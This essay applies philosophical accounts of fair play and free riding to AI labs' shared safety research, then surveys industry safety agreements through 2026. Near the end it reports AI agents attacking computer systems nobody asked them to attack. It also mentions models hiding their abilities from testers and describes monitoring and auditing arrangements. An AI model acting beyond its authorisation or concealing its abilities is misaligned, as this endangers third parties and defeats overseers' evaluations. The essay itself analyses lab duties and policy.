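It is harder to establish whether a lab takes the public's trust willingly, but a company leaves more evidence of its attitudes than a private citizen does, including in its marketing. If a lab tells hospitals that modern AI systems go through rigorous safety testing, and other labs did most of that testing, it is using their record to win customers. An advertisement that describes only the lab's own tests does not show that the lab is using other labs' record.

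Statements to investors are useful evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. If a lab warns shareholders that an accident at any AI company could reduce demand for its products, it understands that its sales depend partly on how careful its rivals are. But the warning is stronger evidence that the lab knows about this benefit than that it accepts it willingly, since a company can depend on something it would not choose to pay for.

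Lobbying can supply the missing part. A lab might urge legislators to reject mandatory testing on the grounds that the industry already tests its models voluntarily. Such a lab knows about the voluntary practice and is asking for it to continue in place of a law that would burden everyone. It can no longer easily say, with Willie, that it would rather do without the benefit than help provide it, because it has asked legislators to rely on other labs' continued testing. The lobbying would be weaker evidence of acceptance if the lab opposed the law only because it thought the required tests were useless.

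Klosko's alternative test would still apply to a lab that had said none of these things. He designed it for goods that people need for an acceptable life, but a lab can also claim to refuse public trust without giving anything up. The lab's managers would have to explain how they would sell their products if customers gave them no credit for the industry's safety record. A lab that sells to hobbyists who run models on their own computers and care little about safety might have a believable answer. One that sells to banks and hospitals would have to show that its own evidence was enough to win their trust, and a lab that could show this would probably already be doing a good deal of safety work.

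### Escaping the duty by refusing safety research

Because the duty depends on acceptance, a lab can avoid it by not using the benefits. Jones would have owed his neighbours nothing if he had gone on drinking the yellow water, and he would have been the one to suffer. But when a lab refuses to use a published method for stopping its model from explaining how to make poisons, most of the danger falls on other people.

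Song accepts a similar result for people who sincerely reject masks and vaccines during a pandemic. He argues that they are not acting unfairly as long as their beliefs are not their own fault, but others can still criticise them for imposing risks. The careless lab's rivals could criticise it for the same reason, but not for failing to do its share. The acceptance view also gives a lab that does not want to contribute a reason to avoid useful research, since using it could create an obligation. A lab that used other labs' published safety methods to make its models safer could owe them a contribution, but it would owe them nothing in fairness if it ignored all those methods and sold only to customers who did not care.

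## The view that receiving an essential good is enough

A careless lab that ignores its rivals' research accepts nothing from them, but their research may still make it safer. Some defenders of fair play therefore drop the acceptance condition for certain goods. Philosophers call this version of the principle non-voluntarist, because people can acquire the duty without choosing to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that seems to support it. Tigers threaten a village, and someone proposes that everyone help collect wood for a fence. The fence will protect even the villagers who want no part of it, yet anyone who stays at home while the others gather wood seems to act unfairly.

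Nozick's neighbours could not easily avoid the broadcasts either, so defenders of this view have to explain what makes the fence different.

### Klosko's presumptive goods

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) answers Nozick by pointing out that Nozick's examples all concern goods of fairly little value. Klosko calls these discretionary goods, and agrees that it is questionable to restrict people's liberty to give them what they could easily do without. He contrasts discretionary goods with presumptive goods, which are so necessary to an acceptable life that we can presume everyone wants them, whatever else they want. His examples are physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs.

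In his view, people who receive a public good have a duty to contribute if the good is worth the effort they put into providing it, the good is presumptively beneficial, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, applies these conditions to Anne, whose fellow citizens bear the burden of defending the country. Anne cannot avoid this protection, and it is not clear how she could seek it. But she could not live an acceptable life without it, so we can presume that she would seek it and pay for it if she had to. Klosko holds that Anne owes a return because she actually receives something vital from other people's efforts. He denies that her duty comes from hypothetical consent, although the presumption about what she would do resembles an appeal to it. He makes the same argument about law and order, environmental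 protection and public health.

People normally have the right to decide for themselves whether to make sacrifices for a joint project. Klosko thinks the importance of essential goods overrides that right, except for people who can show that their circumstances are so unusual that they benefit little from the good.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff doubts that a good has to be essential. He asks why it should matter that you could live without the broadcasts if they are worth the burden to you and everyone contributes a fair share. In *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998), Klosko replies that tastes differ, so it is hard to show that a minor good is worth the burden to any particular person. He also asks who decides what a beneficiary must do. Suppose Jones enjoys the broadcasts and owes something for them. Nobody else can measure her enjoyment, and the neighbours' only real threat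 is to stop broadcasting, which she might not mind. In practice she has to set her own contribution, as listeners to American public radio do. But nobody can do without law and order, which requires large numbers of people to follow common rules. The members of a scheme that provides it can therefore determine what each person owes.

Tosi claims that a lab could not replace the required contribution with one of its own choosing, such as a donation to a university. On Klosko's view, this is true for essential goods, but a lab that benefited from a discretionary good could decide what to contribute in return.

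Many things that governments provide, including roads, are not essential in themselves. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, extends the duty to contribute to some of them with what he calls the indirect argument. Police and armies need roads, bridges and harbours, and modern defence also needs industry and science. Citizens can owe contributions to research facilities, for example, because these support the defence they cannot do without. The argument does not cover opera houses or public parks, so Klosko turns to other moral principles to justify these. Because people will disagree about which roads or laboratories a country needs, he would leave such decisions to reasonably fair democratic procedures, provided that good arguments support the results.

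### Arneson's rule for goods nobody can refuse

The philosopher Richard Arneson had proposed a different revision in 1982, which Cullity (1995) quotes in *Moral Free Riding*. It applies only where people have established a cooperative scheme, so a villager who built the fence alone would have no claim under it. The scheme must supply a benefit that its members cannot withhold from particular people, which excludes Nozick's thrown book, as Taylor's version does. The benefit must be worth the burden to each recipient, not just to the village as a whole, and the scheme must divide its burdens fairly.

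It must also be impractical to get people to contribute by offering private rewards. If the organisers could recruit enough villagers by giving each helper some firewood, nobody would have a duty to help. Finally, recipients must either have accepted the benefit voluntarily or have had no way of doing so. The fence meets this condition because nobody inside it can accept or decline its protection. When a scheme meets all these conditions, the people who have done their share have a right that the other beneficiaries do theirs.

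Arneson does not require the good to be essential. If a year of broadcasts were worth a day's work to everyone on Nozick's street, and the other conditions held, the neighbours could have a claim on anyone who missed a turn.

Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, explains why it matters whether the people who provide a benefit can withhold it. If you could have required payment in advance but handed over the good anyway, you made a gift and waived any right to complain. The fence-builders never had that option, because they cannot stop the fence from protecting the other villagers.

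He also argues that Simmons confuses acting wrongly with deserving blame. Someone who takes your car without permission acts wrongly even if they meant you no harm. Likewise, a person with "weird views" who denies benefiting from national defence is still a free rider, though perhaps not a blameworthy one. The philosopher David Estlund objects that people arguably don't take advantage of others unless they take something. Arneson replies with the example of a robbery in which the cash register springs open and money lands in a bystander's lap. The bystander did nothing to get the money but would be wrong to keep it. This shows that people can exploit others passively, but the comparison is imperfect because a year of protection, unlike the money, can't be given back.

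### Cullity's elves

Cullity agrees that people can owe something for benefits they never accepted, but he doubts that this depends on whether others can withhold the benefits. His main example is a fare-dodger much like Tosi's train passenger. Operators can keep people off a bus or train, so Arneson's principle does not cover the case. Arneson later replied that the other riders' honesty keeps fares low by removing the need for inspectors, and that nobody can withhold these low fares from a particular passenger. The reply works, but it seems a roundabout explanation of why fare-dodging is wrong.

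Cullity proposes a test that also explains why Nozick's examples are so convincing. He imagines that he leaves his shoes outside on his first day in a newly carpeted house. In the morning he is delighted to find them extraordinarily well mended, but then the elves who mended them send him a bill. The price is reasonable and the work is worth it, but it seems fair for him to refuse to pay.

On his account, it is unfair to receive benefits from a scheme and refuse to do what it requires in return if three conditions hold:

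- The participation of others leaves the person better off, even after counting the cost of doing their own share.
- Practically everyone would not be made worse off if people also treated as binding all the other demands that fairness would require them to treat the same way.
- The person is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The elves meet the first condition, since Cullity would rather pay for the mended shoes than have neither the repair nor the bill, but they fail the second. If he had to pay them, in fairness everyone would have to pay for any unrequested service that was worth its price. Cullity thinks trade on these terms would be so inefficient that it would impoverish almost everyone. The fishermen who clean up their polluted lake meet the second condition, because the general rule behind their demand is that each person should make a fair sacrifice to preserve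 everyone's livelihood, and nobody loses from that.

Cullity then changes the case by considering towns where leaving your shoes outside counts as asking someone to mend them. A newcomer who does this and then refuses to pay acts unfairly, even if they had never heard of the custom. The repairers could easily have withheld this good by leaving the shoes alone. Unlike in the earlier case, residents can avoid the charge by taking their shoes indoors, so the custom does not make everyone poorer.

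These conditions rest on an account of what free riders do wrong. The fare-dodger, like the fifth lab in the earlier example, claims a privilege while depending on others to give it up. If everyone travelled free, there would be no bus. Simmons would add that the passenger chose to take the ride, whereas the fisherman who refuses to help carries on as before. Cullity questions whether this choice matters. Paying passengers also intend to take the ride, so that intention cannot be the fault. Nor can the fault be boarding with the intention not to pay, because some fare-dodgers expect a conductor and decide not to pay only when none appears. All fare-dodgers refuse to pay for something that exists only because others are willing to pay, and the fisherman does this too.

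This is a strong argument, but it does not quite refute Simmons. Taking a benefit and refusing to contribute might be unfair together even if neither is unfair alone. Cullity recognises this possibility and claims only that nobody has explained why the combination should matter.

His second condition resembles the question "What if everyone did that?" Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues that the question suits free riding but that moral theorists were wrong to apply it to all conduct. This criticism doesn't seem to affect Cullity, because he applies the question only to what schemes require of their beneficiaries.

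### Trifan's shared preferences

In *What makes free riding wrongful?*, the political philosopher Isabella Trifan (2020) focuses instead on what the people involved want, and calls this the shared preference view. As Brown (2023) describes it, free riding is a failure of impartiality among people who all prefer to receive the same good without contributing to it. Every fisherman would like a clean lake without paying for it. The one who refuses to pay gives himself what they all want, while the others go without it. The elves presumably have no such complaint against the householder, because they mend shoes for money and don't want free repairs.

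Brown thinks this view fails to capture some widespread beliefs about fairness. On her view, free riders do wrong because they are willing to let others work for their good but unwilling to return the favour. Her example is Miguel, who jogs at night in a park that volunteers keep safe but never takes a turn on patrol. With thousands of volunteers available, he adds no real burden to anyone, but he still seems to do something wrong. *Kantian Free Riding* offers another explanation of the wrong, which is that free riders would refuse to do their part whether or not other people shared their preferences.

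### Whether safety and trust are essential goods

Avoiding an AI catastrophe is a presumptive good for people if anything is. Careful testing that stopped an AI model from helping someone release a deadly virus would protect the kind of physical security Klosko has in mind. A lab's employees need this protection as much as anyone else.

The case of the lab itself is less clear, since a company does not have a life that could be acceptable or unacceptable. But almost any plan a company could make depends on living customers, electricity and courts that enforce contracts, so it needs security from catastrophe whatever its other goals. Anyone who finds this too strained could assign the duty to the lab's owners and directors, who need security as other people do.

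But bakers and nurses need this protection too, and few people think they owe AI companies a share of their testing costs. The lake example suggests a reason. Everyone who eats the fish gains from clean water, but only the fishermen have to stop polluting it under the agreement. Labs could likewise agree on rules that bind only companies whose models might be dangerous. That would divide the burden sensibly, but a lab's share would then depend partly on the danger it creates and not only on the protection it receives.

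Klosko's indirect argument would cover some of the safety work that labs share, such as a test of whether a model can help people make weapons, which supports physical security much as roads support the police. It would not cover a paper on making a chatbot's refusals more polite. Someone has to decide which work belongs in the package, and labs have no democratic procedure for this. The largest labs could not just declare their own research essential and expect newcomers to contribute to it.

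Under Arneson's principle, a lab makes a gift if it posts a method online for everyone when it could have licensed it or shared it only with labs that shared their own. Other labs might owe something for the general safety that the research produces, but not for the paper. Simmons's view implies the opposite, because downloading the paper is the clearest case of accepting a benefit, while a lab might never accept the general safety.

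The result of Cullity's test depends on what the publishing labs demand. A lab that billed its rivals for every useful paper would be like the elves, because a general duty to pay for unrequested ideas would make research much harder for everyone. A rule that every lab with dangerous models must test them and share the results looks more like the agreement at the lake.

A rule could still fail Cullity's first condition if its benefits depended on some people breaking it. In another of his cases, several fishermen give up a chemical that is poisoning the fish, and the fish recover. But the fish also need small amounts of the chemical and would have died if everyone had stopped using it. Anyone who refuses to stop can say that they benefit more from the people who ignored the rule than from those who followed it. Suppose the leading labs adopted a rule requiring a year of testing before each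 model's release. A lab that released its models early could argue that testers had learned most of what they knew from models already in public use. For this argument to succeed, the lab would have to show that the rule's benefits depended on early releases, not just that testers had found them useful.

Public trust in AI developers is profitable for labs but not essential in Klosko's sense. People can live acceptable lives without trusting AI companies, and they may be better off distrusting some of them. Losing public trust could bankrupt a lab, but its employees could find other work. Trust is therefore a discretionary good, and a lab that gained from it could choose how to repay the benefit. Arneson's and Cullity's accounts could justify a firmer duty, because they require only that the benefit be worth the burden of contributing. A lab that sells to hospitals would struggle to deny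 that its customers' trust is worth a modest contribution to shared testing.

Arneson's condition about private rewards might still release the lab. If an independent body certified models that passed its tests, labs could use the certificates to win customers. They would have a commercial reason to pay for testing, so no duty of fair play would be needed. Certification would also reduce free riding, since customers could tell the careful labs from the others.

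### A lab that thinks the risks are exaggerated

Suppose the leaders of a lab sincerely believe that an AI catastrophe is a fantasy. They do not test their models for dangerous abilities or share any research. Suppose also that the danger is real and that their rivals' work protects them from it.

Klosko would ask whether people who think testing is pointless believe this only because it suits them, like Anna in Renzo's antidote example. An executive whose fortune depends on releasing models quickly has an obvious motive to believe it. Klosko's own example is people who deny that humans are changing the climate, nearly all of whom, he thinks, have a political or financial reason to do so. He holds that such beliefs do not release people from a duty if the beliefs have no reasonable support.

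The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Klosko calls climate denial unreasonable because it contradicts the overwhelming weight of scientific opinion, but researchers are much more divided about AI catastrophe. On his account, a lab that could point to serious arguments for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe would probably owe nothing for protection from that particular danger. His test of how people would manage without the good does not help much here, because someone who doesn't believe in a danger can truthfully say that they would manage without protection from it.

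The lab's founders might also appeal to a moral conviction, such as the belief that faster progress in AI will save millions of people from disease. Klosko does not ask whether deep moral or religious convictions are plausible, but he requires a clear connection between the conviction and the refusal to contribute. The founders could perhaps refuse to delay a release on these grounds, but their conviction would give them no reason to keep their test results secret.

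For Arneson, whether the lab has a duty depends on the facts. In a 1982 passage that Klosko quotes, Arneson claimed only that people still have the obligation if their ignorance is negligent or culpable. By 2011, he held that even someone who was not to blame for their ignorance could act wrongly by failing to contribute. The sceptical lab would therefore owe its share, however good its reasons for doubting the danger.

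Cullity's answer is harder to determine. His three conditions do not mention what the free rider believes, so under them a lab that benefits without contributing acts unfairly, whatever it believes. But when he explains why free riding is wrong, Cullity describes goods that the free rider "either does or ought to realize are worth paying for". A lab that examined the evidence carefully and reached the wrong conclusion does not fit this description. It might also object that the testing scheme is wasteful, which Cullity accepts as a possible moral objection. But the lab's refusal has to express that objection, so a lab that quietly skips the tests and thinks of the objection later would not qualify.

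On Trifan's view, the lab does nothing unfair if it has no wish for anyone to run the tests, since it then lacks the preference that its rivals share. But its leaders may want the trust that the tests produce. Leaders who would fear losing customers if their rivals gave up testing do want something that those rivals are working to produce.

| Account | The lab has good reasons for its mistake | The lab believes what suits it |
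|---|---|---|
| Klosko | Owes nothing for protection from this danger | Owes a share |
| Arneson | Owes a share, but may not be to blame | Owes a share, and is probably to blame |
| Cullity | Unfair by his conditions, but perhaps not by his explanation of them | Acts unfairly |
| Trifan | Owes nothing unless it wants the tests or the trust they produce | The same |

Arneson seems right that free riding is still unfair when it rests on a mistake, even a reasonable one. But his answer is hard to use because it depends on how dangerous AI really is, which the labs disagree about. They also disagree about how likely the harm is, so the problem remains even if protection can be worth having when no harm occurs.

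Klosko's demand for reasons is more practical because other people can assess the reasons a lab gives. The result may differ from one danger to another. A lab might have a reasonable case that AI will never threaten human survival, but no comparable case that its models could never help criminals break into a hospital's computers. It could then decline to fund research on human extinction and still owe a share of the work on computer security.

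### Whether this is still fair play

Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green argue that if a good is as vital as Klosko says, the duty to help provide it has little to do with free riding. On their view, what matters is that everyone has the good. People would then have a natural duty to help provide it, meaning a duty to everyone that does not depend on any agreement, benefit or shared scheme.

Klosko replies by comparing Anne with Ben, who lives just outside the area that her country defends. If neither contributes, Anne's fellow citizens have a stronger complaint against her than against Ben, although both have failed to help provide a vital good. Carl, who lives in another country that defends him, owes his contribution to the people there. Receiving the benefit therefore seems to matter, and it also determines whom a person owes.

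This is convincing for national defence, but the comparison with Ben cannot be made for a worldwide AI catastrophe, because nobody lives outside the area at risk. Another comparison can still separate the two duties. Suppose a lab discovered that its rivals' tests had never caught anything and had made nobody safer. It would no longer owe its rivals anything for protection, but it would have just as much reason as before to make sure its own models did not kill anyone.

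## The view that safety duties are owed to the public, not to rival labs

A lab would have reason to take safety precautions even if it had no rivals. If it releases a model that can coach someone through making a nerve agent, it endangers people who never joined a safety scheme and may never have heard of the company. Accusing the lab of free riding is a bit like accusing a drunk driver of not doing his share for road safety. The charge may be true, but it leaves out the pedestrians he endangers, who have a complaint whether or not anyone else drives carefully.

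### Duties that need no scheme

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that the principle of fairness accounts for all the obligations people take on through voluntary acts, including the duty to keep promises. He distinguishes these from natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone else. Examples include the duty not to harm or injure others and the duty to help someone in danger when the risk or loss to the helper is not excessive.

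Rawls remarks that a promise not to kill is normally "ludicrously redundant", because the duty already exists. Much the same is true of an industry pledge not to release catastrophically dangerous models. The pledge may help settle which tests labs should run, but a lab that refuses to sign has just as strong a duty not to kill people.

His list mentions harm, but a careless lab may create only a risk of harm that never occurs. Most people would say that someone who races past a school at closing time acts wrongly even if nobody is hurt. The duty cannot forbid all risk, since that would rule out driving, so it must require reasonable precautions, and greater ones where the possible harm is worse. *A Scalar Approach to Vaccination Ethics* cites an argument of this kind from the philosopher Marcel Verweij, who holds that people must take precautions against infecting others. The duty does not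 depend on the people at risk having done anything for the person who endangers them, so benefit, acceptance and reciprocity are irrelevant to it.

Rawls also describes a natural duty of justice. It requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this does not burden them too much. In 1964 he had used fair play to explain why citizens should obey the law. By the time of *A Theory of Justice*, he thought that most citizens had done nothing that could count as the voluntary act that fair play requires, so he based the requirement to obey the law on the duty of justice instead.

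This duty would require a lab to obey any just testing law that applied to it. If there were no such law, the lab would have to help bring one about when it could do so without much sacrifice, perhaps by telling legislators what its own tests had found. A voluntary pact among rival labs is different, because Rawls distinguishes institutions that people are born into from associations that they join. He also says that people to whom a scheme does not yet apply have only a duty not to undermine it. A lab that stayed out of the pact and used nothing it produced would therefore owe it very little.

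### The dispute over vaccination

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people who refuse vaccines. When enough of a population is immune to a disease such as measles, outbreaks soon fade out, and even people without immunity are fairly safe. Refusers enjoy this protection, called herd immunity, without helping to produce it, so many writers have called them free riders. The American doctor Robert Sears came close to recommending free riding when he advised parents who were afraid of the measles vaccine not to share their fears with the neighbours, because the disease would spread if too many people avoided the vaccine.

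Bradley and Navin (2021), in *Vaccine Refusal Is Not Free Riding*, argue that few vaccine refusers are free riders. Most think vaccines are useless or dangerous, so they do not see themselves as avoiding a small contribution to something valuable. Kärki (2021), in *Listening to vaccine refusers*, similarly traces refusal mainly to bad experiences with healthcare and distrust of its institutions. A real free rider should also respond to a modest reward, since the burden being avoided is small. Bradley (2022), a thesis of the same title that reprints the article, considers Ohio's offer of a $1 million lottery prize to people vaccinated against Covid-19. Vaccination rates were falling across the United States, and after the announcement the decline slowed less in Ohio than in the country as a whole.

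In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*, Kelsall (2024) replies, much as Arneson would, that a person can free ride without knowing it. A visitor who travels without a ticket because she has not heard that passengers must buy their own is free riding even before she learns of the rule. Kelsall adds that people who refuse vaccination despite rewards and penalties may be protesting against the pressure, so their refusal shows little about whether they were free riding before it was applied.

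Bradley and Navin have two further arguments that do not depend on what refusers believe. The first is that people contribute to herd immunity by becoming immune, after which they no longer need its protection. Nobody can both contribute to this good and benefit from it, so refusers are not taking something that contributors also enjoy. The second is that vaccination is nearly always in a person's own interest, so most refusers lose by not contributing, whereas free riders gain. About 95% of a population must be immune to prevent measles outbreaks, and the vaccine works in only about 95% of the people who get it, so an unvaccinated person is at some risk almost anywhere.

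In *Can One Both Contribute to and Benefit from Herd Immunity?* (2021), Lucie White answers the first of these arguments by pointing to the wider benefits of Covid-19 vaccination. A vaccinated person may still need a hospital bed for another illness, and also gains when governments lift restrictions and when fewer new variants appear. Kelsall reports that Bradley and Navin responded that a new variant may be milder than the old one, but finds this unconvincing because nobody can know that in advance.

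In *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding*, Verweij (2022) thinks that most people who refuse vaccination free ride, because they can treat their risk of infection as small only when others have been vaccinated. But he denies that this is unfair. Each vaccinated person gets private protection that is worth the trouble on its own, and herd immunity follows without further effort. By contrast, a dike that covers only 90% of the riverbank protects no one, so its builders get nothing for their work. Verweij thinks refusing vaccination is wrong because it imposes risk on others and shows a lack of solidarity with people who cannot be vaccinated.

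Kelsall objects that many young people had little to fear from Covid-19 and were vaccinated mainly to protect others, so for them the private protection was the free extra. This is a good reply for that group, but another of his replies is weaker. He imagines neighbours who pay to repair their road but tell the workmen to skip the stretch by John's house because John will not contribute. The workmen repair it anyway at no extra charge, and Kelsall thinks John still free rides. But each neighbour needed the others' money to get a usable road, and Verweij's point is that vaccinated people do not need one another in this way.

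### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs can both contribute to safety and benefit from what others contribute, so the claim that nobody can do both does not apply to them. A lab that publishes a method for detecting dangerous abilities can still use a rival's method for blocking questions about poisons, and it also gains if the rival avoids a scandal.

Verweij's argument about by-products applies to some safety work. If a lab tests its own models to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers, and the tests are worth the money for those reasons alone, it has no complaint of unfairness when other labs benefit from the resulting public trust. It has a stronger complaint if it gave away research, or delayed a release to meet a shared standard, and lost more than it gained by doing so.

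The argument from harm is much stronger against a careless frontier lab than against a single vaccine refuser. Verweij concedes that the argument is weak where nearly everyone is vaccinated, because one more refusal hardly endangers anybody. He notes that an argument from unfairness would have been welcome for that reason, although he thinks it fails. With AI, by contrast, care at nine labs does not make a tenth lab's model any less able to help someone build a weapon.

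When one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster, its rivals' precautions may not protect anyone, including the lab itself, so there may be no benefit for it to take unfairly. The rivals can complain that the lab ruined the protection they were trying to build, but that is a complaint about damage rather than unfairness, and the members of the public put in danger have a more serious complaint.

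### A careful lab that contributes nothing

Fair play is a more plausible basis for a duty when nobody is in danger. Klosko describes a large community that keeps its air clean by driving less and fitting catalytic converters. One resident, Adam, does neither. He harms no one, because the air will stay clean as long as most people cooperate and his car makes no detectable difference. Yet he breathes the air that the others keep clean, and he seems to be a typical free rider. Klosko thinks natural duties cannot explain what Adam does wrong.

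A lab could be in Adam's position. Suppose it tests every model thoroughly and holds back the dangerous ones, using methods and software that its rivals developed and released. It publishes nothing and lends no engineers to shared projects. The public has no complaint about its products, but its rivals may feel that it has taken advantage of them.

Someone who relies only on natural duties could reply that the lab does nothing wrong, and the earlier argument from Heath's view of competition gives this reply some support. They could also reply that the lab has a duty to help protect the public from AI in general, beyond making its own products safe. This would be a positive duty, like the duty to rescue someone. Klosko argues that positive natural duties raise problems about both how much they can demand and what they require.

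Klosko compares two rescues to show that a duty to help tends to lapse when helping requires a large sacrifice. April should pull a drowning man out of a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes. Dan probably has no duty to enter a burning building that may soon collapse, although the life at stake is just as valuable. Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, makes the same point against Rawls. If the duty of justice lapses when the burden is large, it is too weak to require heavy taxes or military service. If it does not lapse, Rawls needs to explain why people would agree to such a demanding duty. Klosko thinks the only good explanation is that they need what their own state provides, which reintroduces reciprocity.

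Christopher Wellman tries to avoid this problem by subtracting what rescuers gain from what they lose. April gives up less if the drowning man will pay for her shoes. Klosko answers that she gets this money only by rescuing him, whereas a conscript would enjoy national defence whether or not he served, because one soldier makes no detectable difference. Wellman's idea works better for labs, since there are few of them and each can make a noticeable difference. In the earlier five-lab example, a lab that contributes 20 units gets 8 back, so its net loss is 12.

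A general duty to help does not settle who must help whom. Allen Buchanan argues that everyone must help to give all people access to institutions that protect their human rights. Klosko asks why this duty should require a resident of El Paso, Texas, to support people in distant Maine rather than those just across the border in Juárez, who need help much more. A similar problem arises in safety research. Suppose nobody knows how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities from testers, and finding out would take fifty researchers a year. Any large lab, university or government could hire them. Each has some reason to help, but the general duty does not determine which one must pay.

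These objections are much weaker against the duty not to endanger people. An airline that cannot afford to maintain its planes must stop flying them, however much money it loses. Klosko himself allows, in a note on Kant, that costs are probably easier to deal with when a duty is negative. The duty not to endanger people is also clearer, because whoever creates the danger owes it to the people at risk. It can even require research, since a lab that cannot tell whether its model is safe must either find out or withhold it.

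But once one lab has done this research and released it, the others can use the results to make their own models safe. They then endanger nobody, so the lab that paid for the research has no complaint against them under the duty not to endanger. That duty also gives labs little reason to research dangers that no present model poses. Klosko is right that some other principle has to determine how labs share this work.

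In *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (2018), Alberto Giubilini, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu suggest a way to combine fairness with a duty to the public. They argue that a community has a collective obligation to achieve herd immunity, and that a person who refuses to do their part acts unfairly even if there is not yet any herd immunity to free ride on. Suppose a community has herd immunity against measles but not against HPV. An argument based on free riding would support only measles vaccination, but theirs supports both. Bradley and Navin also leave room for this kind of fairness, as a way of dividing the work of protecting others.

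If AI labs had a collective duty to protect the public from their industry's products, it would cover shared tests that nobody has built yet. It would also explain what is wrong in the case where all five labs contribute nothing, since all five would be failing in the same duty even though none of them free rides. It is hard to show that competing companies form a group that can have such a duty, and then to derive each lab's share from it. A lab that doubts it belongs to such a group would still have to make its own models safe.

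### Risk and free riding in four labs

Whether a lab is dangerous is a separate question from whether it free rides. The table assumes that the labs' shared work forms a fair scheme and that every lab in it knows this. The last column concerns protection from catastrophe, and Klosko thinks that receiving an essential good of this kind is enough to create a duty of fair play.

| Lab | Natural duties | Fair play, if it requires acceptance | Fair play, if receiving an essential good is enough |
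|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky and a free rider:** releases untested models, uses rivals' research and gives nothing | Wrongs the public | Also wrongs the contributors | Also wrongs the contributors, and would do so even if it ignored their research |
| **Risky only:** pays its full share but releases a model despite signs of danger | Wrongs the public | Not unfair | Not unfair |
| **A free rider only:** makes its models safe with rivals' tools and gives nothing | Does not endanger anyone, but may have a limited duty to help | Wrongs the contributors | Wrongs the contributors if their work protects it |
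| **Neither:** makes its models safe and pays its share | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |

Defenders of fair play can also accept natural duties, so for them the last two columns add to the first. Rawls says that a person can have both a natural duty and an obligation to support the same institution, and that people who have used a system to advance their aims are more tightly bound to it. A sceptic like Nozick could condemn both risky labs for endangering people and still deny that any of the four labs owes its rivals anything.

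The charge of free riding can miss much of what is wrong when a lab contributes its share to a safety scheme and then releases a dangerous model. Rivals could call the release unfair only if the scheme's rules also required the precaution that the lab skipped. But contributing to the scheme does not entitle the lab to endanger people, just as paying road tax does not entitle a driver to speed.

The views disagree most about the careful free rider. It probably treats the contributors unfairly if it relies on work they took on real burdens to produce under shared rules. But this is a smaller wrong than putting lives at risk. Rawls finds it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to do good when the two are clearly distinct, and fair play is only a prima facie duty. A lab that can't afford both to check its own models and to pay into a shared fund should check its models first.

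## Whether the labs' safety agreements form a fair cooperative scheme

The comparison of the four labs assumed that AI companies share a fair scheme and know that they do. Without such a scheme, a lab that doesn't contribute may be reckless or mean, but it has no fellow members to treat unfairly. The principle of fair play applies only to schemes with shared rules that most members follow and terms that are at least reasonably just. AI companies have signed several safety agreements since 2023, but signing them does not prove that most companies follow shared rules or that the terms are reasonably just.

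### What the companies have signed

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists Amazon and Meta as members. The Forum has a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary arrangement for members to exchange information, though it has published few details of how the exchange works.

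The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a framework setting its own limits on the risks it would tolerate and explaining how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks within those limits.

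The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

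In September 2026, several industry leaders called for more ambitious measures. Agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to "unchecked" progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states later.

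Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods and finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would host them too. Musk also backed a slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

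On 29 September, leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI in general. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

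Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

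France hosted the most recent agreement, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies as signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Domyn, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, omits Sakana AI without explanation and lists nine governments instead of six. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

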